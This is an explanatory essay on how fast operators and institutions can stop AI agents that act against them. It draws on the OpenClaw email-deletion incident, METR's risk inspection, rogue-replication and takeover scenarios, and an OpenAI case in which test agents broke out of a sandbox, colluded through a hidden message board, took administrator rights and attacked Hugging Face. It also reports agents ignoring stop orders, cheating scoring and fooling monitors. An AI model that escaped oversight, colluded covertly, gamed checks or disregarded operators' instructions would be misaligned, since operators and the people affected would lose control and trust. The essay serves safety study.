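# How fast people and institutions can shut down AI systems that act against their operators

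## What it takes to stop an AI system

Shutting down an AI system means ending its ability to act and then making sure that it cannot start again. This is a minor matter for a chatbot that only writes text, but it matters more for an agent, which is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. Agents send messages, run programs and change files, often faster than a person can follow and sometimes against their operators' wishes. The resulting harm depends largely on how long the operators take to respond.

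A small incident in February 2026 illustrates much of what makes an AI system hard to stop. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had connected an agent, OpenClaw, to her email and told it to suggest deletions but make none without her approval. It began deleting in bulk anyway. Screenshots that Willison (2026) described on his blog show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then typing orders to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while the commands kept running. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed every process there, according to a message from her quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

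Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when her large inbox filled that space, the software compressed the older text and her instruction was lost. This explanation is probably right, though she was not certain it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told a commenter she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but she had just restated the rule in her question, and a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. The record consists of her posts and screenshots, which may be why the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her mail.

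### Four intervals and a deadline

Detection time runs from the first harmful or forbidden action to the moment someone responsible knows of it. Yue's is unknown because the published account does not give the time of the first deletion. Decision time runs from that knowledge to an order to stop. Yue's was about a minute, if her question at 6:00 marks the moment she knew. Halt time runs from the order to the moment the system has stopped acting. Yue's was more than a minute, since she was still typing orders at 6:03 and had not yet reached the machine. Clean-up time runs from the halt until every copy, stolen credential and foothold is gone. Yue probably had little to clean up, since the system was one program on one computer.

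How quickly Meta's AI alignment director could halt OpenClaw depended on how she worded the order. Other users told her that the developers had hard-coded a plain "stop" into the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She had typed longer phrases. Soon afterward, version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) added the stop commands "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", which covers two of her three orders.

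Any message other than a recognised stop command reaches the model as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a documentation page for a later version, such a message does not interrupt a command that is already running; the model sees it after the command finishes and then chooses its next step. A request to stop in everyday language therefore gives the user no confirmation that anything has stopped, whereas a recognised stop command takes a separate route that cancels the work and reports the outcome. With any agent, asking the model to stop works only if the model complies, but ending the program that runs it does not require compliance. A kill switch, meaning a prepared means of stopping a system on a person's order, must work without the model's compliance to be useful against an agent that disregards instructions.

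Detection, decision and halt time together make up the response time. What they have to beat is the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm in question. With both sides counted from the first harmful action, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + halt time < time to the point of no return

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent starts copying a customer database to an outside server at 2:00 a.m., and that the full copy takes 90 minutes. An alert reaches the engineer on call at 2:50. She can't tell whether a colleague scheduled the transfer, so she wakes her manager, who orders it stopped at 3:20. Blocking the transfer takes another 15 minutes. The total response time is 50 + 30 + 15 = 95 minutes, so the copy finishes five minutes before the block takes effect.

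If the copying ran at a steady pace, a kill switch that halted the system in one minute would have cut the total time to 81 minutes and kept a tenth of the database from being copied out. Letting the engineer act alone after a ten-minute check would have cut the total to 75 minutes and protected a sixth. If the copying had taken only 40 minutes, neither change would have protected any data, because detection alone took 50.

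Each harm has its own point of no return. For the database as a whole it came after 90 minutes, but for the first customer on the list it came within seconds. Yue's agent moved mail to the trash or the archive, and mail services usually let people restore such messages for a while, so she could probably still recover most of her inbox when she reached the computer. In most emergencies nobody knows beforehand when that point will come, and it can pass before anyone notices a problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before people detect the risk.

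The time needed to stop a system excludes clean-up, which begins after the halt, but neglecting clean-up can mean having to stop the system again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts the incident, from "threat neutralisation", which removes its cause. The paper considers systems that leave dormant copies of themselves on other devices, which would resume if responders lifted containment before finishing neutralisation. It is a planning framework and gives no case of this happening, though the same reasoning applies to ordinary malware.

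The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out computer security's standard cycle for such work in 2012. That version had four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. NIST's current guide, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), keeps detection, response and recovery as the stages of an incident. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it puts continuing preparation beneath these stages, with a layer of lessons learned in between. Neither version has a separate stage for deciding to stop a system, although that decision took almost a third of the response time in the invented example.

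### What people switch off

An order to stop "the system" can refer to very different things. The smallest is a process, a single running program, which a person with the right permissions can end in seconds. But ending one program may not end others it has started. According to OpenClaw's documentation, interrupting the agent sometimes ends only its wait for a background command, and the command keeps running. Yue avoided this problem by killing everything running on the machine.

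Ending an agent's process leaves its credentials valid, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in to other services. A useful agent holds many of them. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found that a badly configured OpenClaw installation lets outsiders read its complete credential file over the internet, and a quick search turned up hundreds of exposed servers (Krebs on Security, 2026). Anyone who has copied the credentials can keep using them after the agent is shut down. Revoking them takes longer than ending the process because someone has to know the full list and cancel each one at the service that issued it.

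Cutting network access can stop an agent whose processes nobody has found. It tends to take longer still, because the same connections carry other people's work and the engineers must know every route out, which they can be wrong about. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal environments that the companies had thought secure. OpenAI's agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

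Training a model means using many processors to adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a training run may occupy a large number of machines at once. So may an evaluation run, in which testers give a model a batch of tasks. Stopping either kind of run means halting every worker process, and saving the run's state if anyone hopes to resume it. Because stopping a run leaves expensive hardware idle, the engineer who sees the trouble may well lack the authority to order it. The technical step of shutting down a public service can still be short, but customers have built products on the model, so the company has to warn them, offer a replacement or accept that their products will break.

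The last step is to delete every checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights that someone could use to run the model again. Copies may be in backups or with cloud providers and partner firms, and people have to find them all first. Deleting them also destroys evidence that investigators need and loses the money spent on training. If the developer has published the weights, strangers have copies too, and no order can get all of those deleted.

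The steps do not always get slower in this order, since pulling out one cable can be quicker than cancelling twenty keys. But each step usually involves more machines and more people than the one before, and more of those people have a reason to object. Gruetzemacher extends the list to national networks and the power supply for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Shutting these down would itself endanger people, including patients on life support.

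None of these measures recalls what an agent has already sent. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected OpenClaw to his phone messages, and it sent more than 500 of them to him, his wife and random contacts, according to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*. Killing the program would have stopped further messages but left those already sent on other people's phones. The same is true of payments and leaked files, where the results are worse.

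Software can spread in this way too. In an attack that began in January 2026, also reported by Krebs on Security, someone put an instruction in the title of a bug report, and an AI system that sorted reports for the coding assistant Cline followed it. The attacker used this to add a malicious package to an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A human carried out this attack, but if an agent had done it alone, cleaning up would still require reaching thousands of machines that belong to other people.

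### Why organisations hesitate

Yue owned the computer, the inbox and the agent, and didn't need anyone's permission to stop the agent. Organisations are slower, partly because of institutional inertia, the tendency to carry on as before despite having information that supports stopping. Inertia doesn't require bad faith and comes mostly from ordinary features of working life. It mainly lengthens the time organisations take to decide.

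Unclear authority is the most obvious source of delay. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in these fields who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The board or executives were named by 28 percent, the head of information or technology by 18 percent, and the head of security by 13 percent, while 20 percent did not know. Responsibility for harm differs from authority to halt a system, but people who are unsure who is responsible are unlikely to be sure who has that authority. There is even less clarity beyond individual firms, where Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

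In the same poll, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent said it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave an estimate therefore said they could do it within an hour. These beliefs are mostly untested, since ISACA (2026) reported that only 12 percent have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly. The respondents work in many fields, so the figures describe ordinary users of AI better than the laboratories that build it.

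Stopping an AI system costs money immediately, and an identifiable manager bears that cost, while the harm that a timely stop prevents is never seen. Gruetzemacher concludes that decision-makers are more likely to order a shutdown if they know it will do only manageable damage, so making backup arrangements in advance shortens the response. He gives no data for this effect, but it would be surprising if it didn't exist.

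Evidence is also ambiguous in the early stages, when stopping would help most. The engineer in the invented example saw a large transfer, which could have been a backup. The problem is broader for advanced AI, because researchers disagree about which warning signs matter, and Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Waiting for better evidence is often sensible, but it uses up the time before the point of no return, and the person waiting seldom knows how much time is left.

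Fear of false alarms gives people another reason to wait. A simple rule is to stop the system when the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm a stop would prevent, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a stop costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm (again, invented figures), stopping is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent. If 4 percent of alarms are real, someone who follows this rule will, on average, spend $24 million on 24 unnecessary stops for every $1 million stop that prevents $50 million of harm. The policy is right on average, but colleagues will remember the unnecessary stops as blunders, and few people's careers would survive 24 of them.

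One remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops a system without a human decision when it passes a set limit. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, where they can trip early and reset quickly. Against a system that works to undermine its operators, he prefers deliberate, authorised escalation because an adversary adapts. A circuit breaker removes the decision time for the events it covers, but someone still has to choose the limit and may set it too high for fear of false alarms.

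Past false alarms have a subtler effect. After ten of them, it is reasonable to give the eleventh alarm less weight, but it is a mistake to do so when conditions have changed. A long stretch without trouble has the same effect. Yue had run her agent for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. The agent waited for her approval there as instructed, and she said afterwards that this had made her overconfident.

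## The scenarios in which people respond too slowly

Many accounts of AI catastrophe include a stage at which people could still stop the system but don't act in time. There are four proposed explanations for this, which are easy to confuse. AI may act faster than people can follow, or people may depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Copies of it may have spread to machines that nobody can reach soon enough. Developers may also keep using a model after they catch it misbehaving. These explanations concern different parts of the response, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

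### Speed

Katja Grace and two co-authors set out the argument from speed in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future effects of AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) has four steps. Advancing AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and a future that people don't steer will probably be bad for them. Grace and her co-authors compare the problem to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. A faster kill switch would not shorten the time people take to detect a problem and decide what to do, just as better brakes don't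 shorten a driver's reaction time.

People have less time to respond during an incident if the AI system works faster than the people it replaced. Rapid progress from one generation of models to the next also shortens the time they have between incidents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Grace and her co-authors quote, worried that highly capable systems could arrive soon after the first serious warning shots (early failures that people survive and could learn from), leaving researchers and governments little time to act on the evidence.

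A faster AI system reaches the point of no return sooner, while an engineer who needs 30 minutes to understand an alert still needs 30 minutes. Detection and decision take longer only if the system does so much that people need hours to work out what happened. These scenarios also require a harm that a computer can complete at its own pace, such as copying files. Building a weapons factory doesn't qualify, because the builders have to wait for deliveries and for concrete to set.

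AI Impacts lists several objections. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, and the same argument would seem to apply to many technologies that turned out to be manageable. It is also unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival so far. The objection most relevant to a single incident is that AI will speed up the detection of problems as well as the problems themselves. This is a good reply on detection, but someone must still decide how to respond unless a circuit breaker acts automatically. The speed premise would look weak if, over many serious incidents, automated checks kept halting agents before they did lasting harm.

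People can also be slow when nothing is rushing them. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay from March 2026, argues that humanity's response to artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be extremely incompetent. One of its examples is a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the reversal trained the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. This mishap in an experiment is weak evidence about how people behave in an emergency, but it shows that detection can take all night even when the model isn't trying to hide.

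### Dependence

Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British Foreign Office asked him that question. He compares some AI systems to firms that are "too big to fail". Once other valuable things depend on a system, switching it off damages them, so a shutdown is harder to justify. People who care about those things also have a reason to oppose it, which makes it unclear who the "we" in the question is. Sourbut expects this collateral damage to cause the earliest difficulties in unplugging AI. He thinks emotional attachment to AI systems, and misplaced concern for their welfare, may create as much resistance as economic dependence.

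Dependence on an AI system mostly lengthens decision time. It can also lengthen halt time if engineers have to put a replacement in place before they can safely disconnect the system.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two disasters of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue goals they can easily measure, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people care about. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People do get richer for a while, and intellectuals disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a definite point at which most people recognise that things have gone badly wrong. It is then unclear when the problem would count as detected, and a country that stops anyway falls behind its rivals economically and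 militarily.

The other disaster is sudden. Some AI systems learn to seek influence, and they behave well for as long as that gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. The disruption puts other systems in conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too, and people can't run the economy without them. Christiano argues that society could protect itself by relying less on fragile machines beforehand, but that this might cost so much that nobody does it without a clear warning shot. He adds that if people are good at suppressing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that would frighten them into preparing.

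Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines a more careful society. Automated factories, investment funds and armies grow too complicated for people to understand, and each time a system cheats, people respond with better sensors and stricter audits. For years they could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, so they continue. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail without any sign of it in the reports, and by then people are far too slow to improve them. Christiano says the society in this story is more competent than he expects ours to be, and the outcome is worse than he expects. The story centres on about three years of rapid change, and he says a much slower transition would make it significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

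These scenarios require that people come to depend on an AI system before they recognise the danger, and that they have no substitute ready when they do. A business that loses one company's model can often switch to a competitor's, unless the competitors' models fail at the same time or responders have to shut them down too. Dependence would seem a weaker obstacle to shutdown if a government or company switched off a widely used system for safety reasons and its users coped within days.

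Preparation could help people respond in time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a paper on halting dangerous AI activities in which researchers say that the necessary technology must exist before anyone needs it. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because delay will make it harder. They warn that without such work, a halt will be difficult even if the will to order one exists.

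### Spread

Operators can halt machines they know about and control, but they would lose this ability if an agent copied its weights to outside computers. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this possibility in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model. In this model, agents get money legally or through crime, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves, and spread those copies across many places so that no single raid ends the operation. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale.

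When an AI system spreads to more places, halting it takes longer, and the time needed to remove every copy grows even more because a dormant copy does nothing that would reveal it. Suppose, as an invented example, that copies run in 100 places and responders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding every copy is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have an even chance of finding them all, responders would need a 99.3 percent chance of finding each one.

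The hiding places may not be independent, though, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a mistake that exposes one hiding place may expose all of them. People who take rogue replication seriously therefore imagine dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. They point out that governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks and insurgent groups completely, even with great resources.

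Sceptics reply that the rogue agents' weak point is their need for computing power. The largest models may not fit on a single server with eight high-end processors, so each cell would need scarce and expensive equipment. It might be fairly easy to stop rogue agents from paying for this equipment, even if stopping the crimes that fund them is hard. Defenders of the threat model doubt this, because it would mean controlling who can buy or rent machines that many legitimate customers use. Sourbut thinks that licensing and monitoring computing power would probably come too late once a self-copying system was at large.

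Much depends on what "hard to shut down" means. An agent that rents machines from several cloud companies, and starts a new copy whenever one disappears, has a much easier task than an agent that breaks into secured private computing centres. A few copies hiding on rented servers might also evade the police for years without ever gaining the resources to do serious damage. Responders could test the premise by hunting for every copy of an agent in a controlled exercise. If they regularly succeeded within hours, that would count against the premise, and so would evidence that agents can't keep paying for and running their own machines.

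Players in a tabletop exercise in Washington lost because the AI spread before they could contain it, according to one participant. The organisers had adapted the exercise from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies race to build systems that escape human control. The players included well-known AI thinkers and people who had worked in government. When the AI openly went rogue, they ordered an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to expand its power again, and that they had therefore lost. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them against it.

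A single exercise proves very little, and the players in this one never acted out the AI's return to power. They concluded in a discussion at the end that it would happen, and a group with other views on AI might have concluded that the AI had been defeated. Their judgement also depended heavily on the game's assumption that the AI was superintelligent. The exercise is useful mainly as an illustration of how an order to stop can come in time and still fail because carrying it out takes months.

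### Carrying on after a warning

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, doubts that catching an AI in an escape attempt would persuade its developer to withdraw it. He argued this in 2024 and discussed it in *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid. He returns to the point in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, where a "schemer" is a model that pretends to cooperate with its developers while working against them. A responsible company might keep a known schemer running because the model helps reduce the danger from other companies' AIs. A less responsible company might do the same without a good reason.

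This premise lengthens decision time, possibly indefinitely. Shlegeris thinks a reasonable company that finds a schemer should at least announce it and halt nearly all use of every model that is about as capable or more so. The company should resume only if independent experts agree that resuming is its best way to reduce risk. He guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't be this responsible.

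He is less pessimistic about what would happen next. The developer would learn from each failed attack how the model attacks, and he suspects that continued use would bring only one to five times as much risk as the company had already taken before it first caught the model. After between 10 and 1,000 caught attempts, the developer could probably train away most of the behaviour. These figures are his judgement, informed by some preliminary experiments, and they assume the developer catches the attempts. The main danger of continuing to use the model is therefore that it gets more chances to attack, though a later attempt would still have to succeed.

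The type of evidence probably affects how long a company hesitates. An obvious attack, such as an attempt to start an unauthorised copy, is easier to explain to executives than a long series of small suspicious choices in software or research. Shlegeris calls the second kind of failure much more confusing to reason about. If a model never did anything dramatic, its developer could debate for months.

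General worry about AI does not guarantee that developers will stop, either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an intense debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go, fuelled by a burst of progress including GPT-6 Astra in September. But the staff were debating the direction of the whole field, not what to do with a model that had just attacked the company, so the debate only weakly supports Shlegeris's view. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of that view, in which developers never stop.

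### When one premise is enough

Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. He says a system doesn't need all six, because enough of any one can suffice. The slow disaster Christiano described in 2019 is an example, as it needs only dependence. Christiano says he would be scared even if the world had several years to respond. His sudden disaster adds speed, because the failures cascade faster than people can repair them. The 2021 story also combines dependence with speed. In the Washington exercise, the players had already overcome any dependence and reluctance, and lost because of the copies that remained.

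A scenario that begins with a single AI company catching its model early needs all four premises to end in disaster. The company must carry on anyway. The model must get copies out, because otherwise the company could still stop it on its own machines. Those copies must do their damage before investigators find them. And the outside world must depend too heavily on AI or its infrastructure to switch off the networks and data centres that the copies use. If any of these premises fails, people have a good chance of stopping the system.

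Any estimate of the danger depends on whether it requires all four premises or only one. If each premise had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 6 percent, and the chance that at least one held would be about 94 percent. But the premises are connected. For instance, competition makes companies more likely both to depend on AI systems and to carry on using them, which raises the chance that all four premises hold and lowers the chance that at least one does. Harm also requires an AI system capable of exploiting a premise that holds.

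### METR's inspection of four companies

The best evidence that people could still have stopped a rogue system in early 2026 comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence to assess whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

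METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The main reason was that the agents' abilities were uneven. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk, describes a test in which a METR researcher wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of evading Anthropic's monitoring. The company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Agents also disguised suspicious commands in ways that made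 them more conspicuous. A rogue deployment would have to avoid such errors for weeks, because the company could compare network, billing and cloud records, and one inconsistency might expose it.

METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. On one programming task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat the scoring in about 80 percent of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. A model like that might take extra computing power just to finish its work. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

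Part of the evidence on opportunity comes from the same researcher, David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But he estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned model within a few days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful. Anthropic could then find and undo most of the model's early sabotage. METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so an automated monitor that read this reasoning along with their actions (a chain-of-thought monitor) had a good chance of catching them.

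Detection that takes days or weeks is slow. METR's conclusion is reassuring because the agents of early 2026 couldn't do much in that time, but the next model might be able to do more. The phrase "high-priority effort" also applies only once the company has noticed the problem and decided to act. METR's findings are therefore strong evidence against the spread premise for that period, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would hesitate because it depends on the system or carry on as before.

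The published account is probably somewhat kinder to the companies than a compulsory inspection would have been. Companies could leave the pilot without public notice until they approved the use of their information, and they could redact or anonymise what METR published about them. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

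METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

### The case from slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general reason to expect a timely response. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change much more slowly than models improve. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They think people will not hand over important decisions to a system that has not first proved reliable in less important ones. They also recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, and ordinary controls such as monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers.

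If they are right, the dependence premise is much weaker. Society would come to rely on AI slowly enough to notice failures and keep alternatives available, which is consistent with Christiano's own remark about slower transitions. Their argument is weakest for AI companies, which adopt their own products very quickly. These companies already let agents write code for the next generation of agents, while a hospital may wait ten years before trusting an agent with its records. METR found agents already doing significant engineering work inside AI companies in early 2026.

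### After July 2026

Within about two months of METR's publication, agents at OpenAI had done several things that a rogue deployment would need to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they reached the internet, attacked Hugging Face, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that no human noticed the agents cooperating at the time. Although METR had judged agents poor at stealth, they need little of it where nobody is monitoring them.

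This doesn't refute METR's findings. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability under reduced safeguards, and the incident was driven mainly by a research model that METR may never have assessed. The economist Samuel Hammond, as cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He places this incident in the first category, so by his definition the spread premise had not yet been tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which analyzes this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, leaves open whether the leading companies have crossed a shared capability threshold.

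Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report and co-wrote a later investigation into the Hugging Face attack, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Some readers took estimates she published afterwards as a forecast of an AI takeover within six months. According to one reader's account of her clarification, she meant that agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within that time, as the first step in a longer sequence. She presumably had a more durable kind of deployment in mind, since METR had already found small ones plausible in the spring.

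In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that political institutions move too slowly in the time between incidents. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a law that takes two years to pass would address models that the companies have already replaced.

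METR's planned second assessment would most directly test whether its reassurance from the spring still holds. The newest entry on METR's list of risk assessments is the Hugging Face investigation, dated August 26, 2026.

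## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, April to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. OpenAI began stopping its agents on July 19, after some had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. It did not learn until July 20 that they had attacked Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour in May.

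The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. These accounts overlap on the days of the attack, but OpenAI is almost the only source for what happened inside the company before and after it.

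The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's network that fetches software packages from outside. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the work, was an unnamed research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

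### Eleven weeks of warning signs

The earliest sign was a file that an agent saved to Artifactory on April 20. Agents were supposed to fetch software from the server, not store files on it. The file did no harm, and OpenAI's report doesn't indicate that anyone noticed it at the time. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Agents with other tasks found the note and added their own, and soon they were using the server as a message board. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

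On May 26 at 18:24 (all times in this case are UTC), agents got Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for them, which OpenAI had not allowed. Agents in an unrelated job reached Hugging Face the same evening by another route. They found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

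At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or whom it told, and it doesn't mention anything being stopped afterward. OpenAI began training the persistent research model on June 11, according to a timeline Willison compiled from the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). The new model could access the same server and the notes earlier models had left there.

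On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights and created two administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a Saturday, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders worked out much of what had happened. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

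OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. One likely reason is that agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so suspicious traffic from a run may have looked normal. The responders also seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, since the report's first mention of their discovery is dated July 5. By June 29, agents were running their own code on the server.

A crash finally interrupted the agents late on July 4, a Saturday and a US public holiday, when their heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Staff trying to restore it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they found that agents had administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also reported the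 flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7.

The repair, which changed only the server, blocked the method the agents had been using, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 failed. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had both a message board and a way onto the internet. The company later reviewed the model's written reasoning from training and found that it had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and had sometimes received a reward for doing so. Deleting the message board did not change what the model had learned, and agents running on the model built another board within three days.

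### Who knew, and who could decide

The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July had each seen part of the problem, but by July 6 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not connected these findings. OpenAI says these leaders did not yet know that the message board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board on June 27, but that information had not reached the leaders.

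OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may require specialists from several teams. The company now intends to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, which suggests that those powers were unclear before, at least for a misbehaving model. In June, someone looking for a security incident would have seen a test causing odd traffic on an internal network. The agents were also cooperating in ways that nobody had asked for, but the specialists who would look for that kind of model misbehaviour were probably not on call.

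An automated check could have made up for some of this. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, but mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on research runs like these. It says the monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios' account fits the June 27 signal better, because staff received it, investigated it and decided to let the run continue.

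This was a failure of detection or of decision, depending on who counts as "someone responsible". If the team that saw forbidden internet access in May counts, detection was almost immediate and OpenAI took 54 days to begin the shutdown. If detection is dated from the on-call staff of June 27, OpenAI took 22 days. If only the leaders count, detection took until July 19 or 20. In May and June, people had the facts but did not yet understand what they meant, so a faster kill switch would not have helped then.

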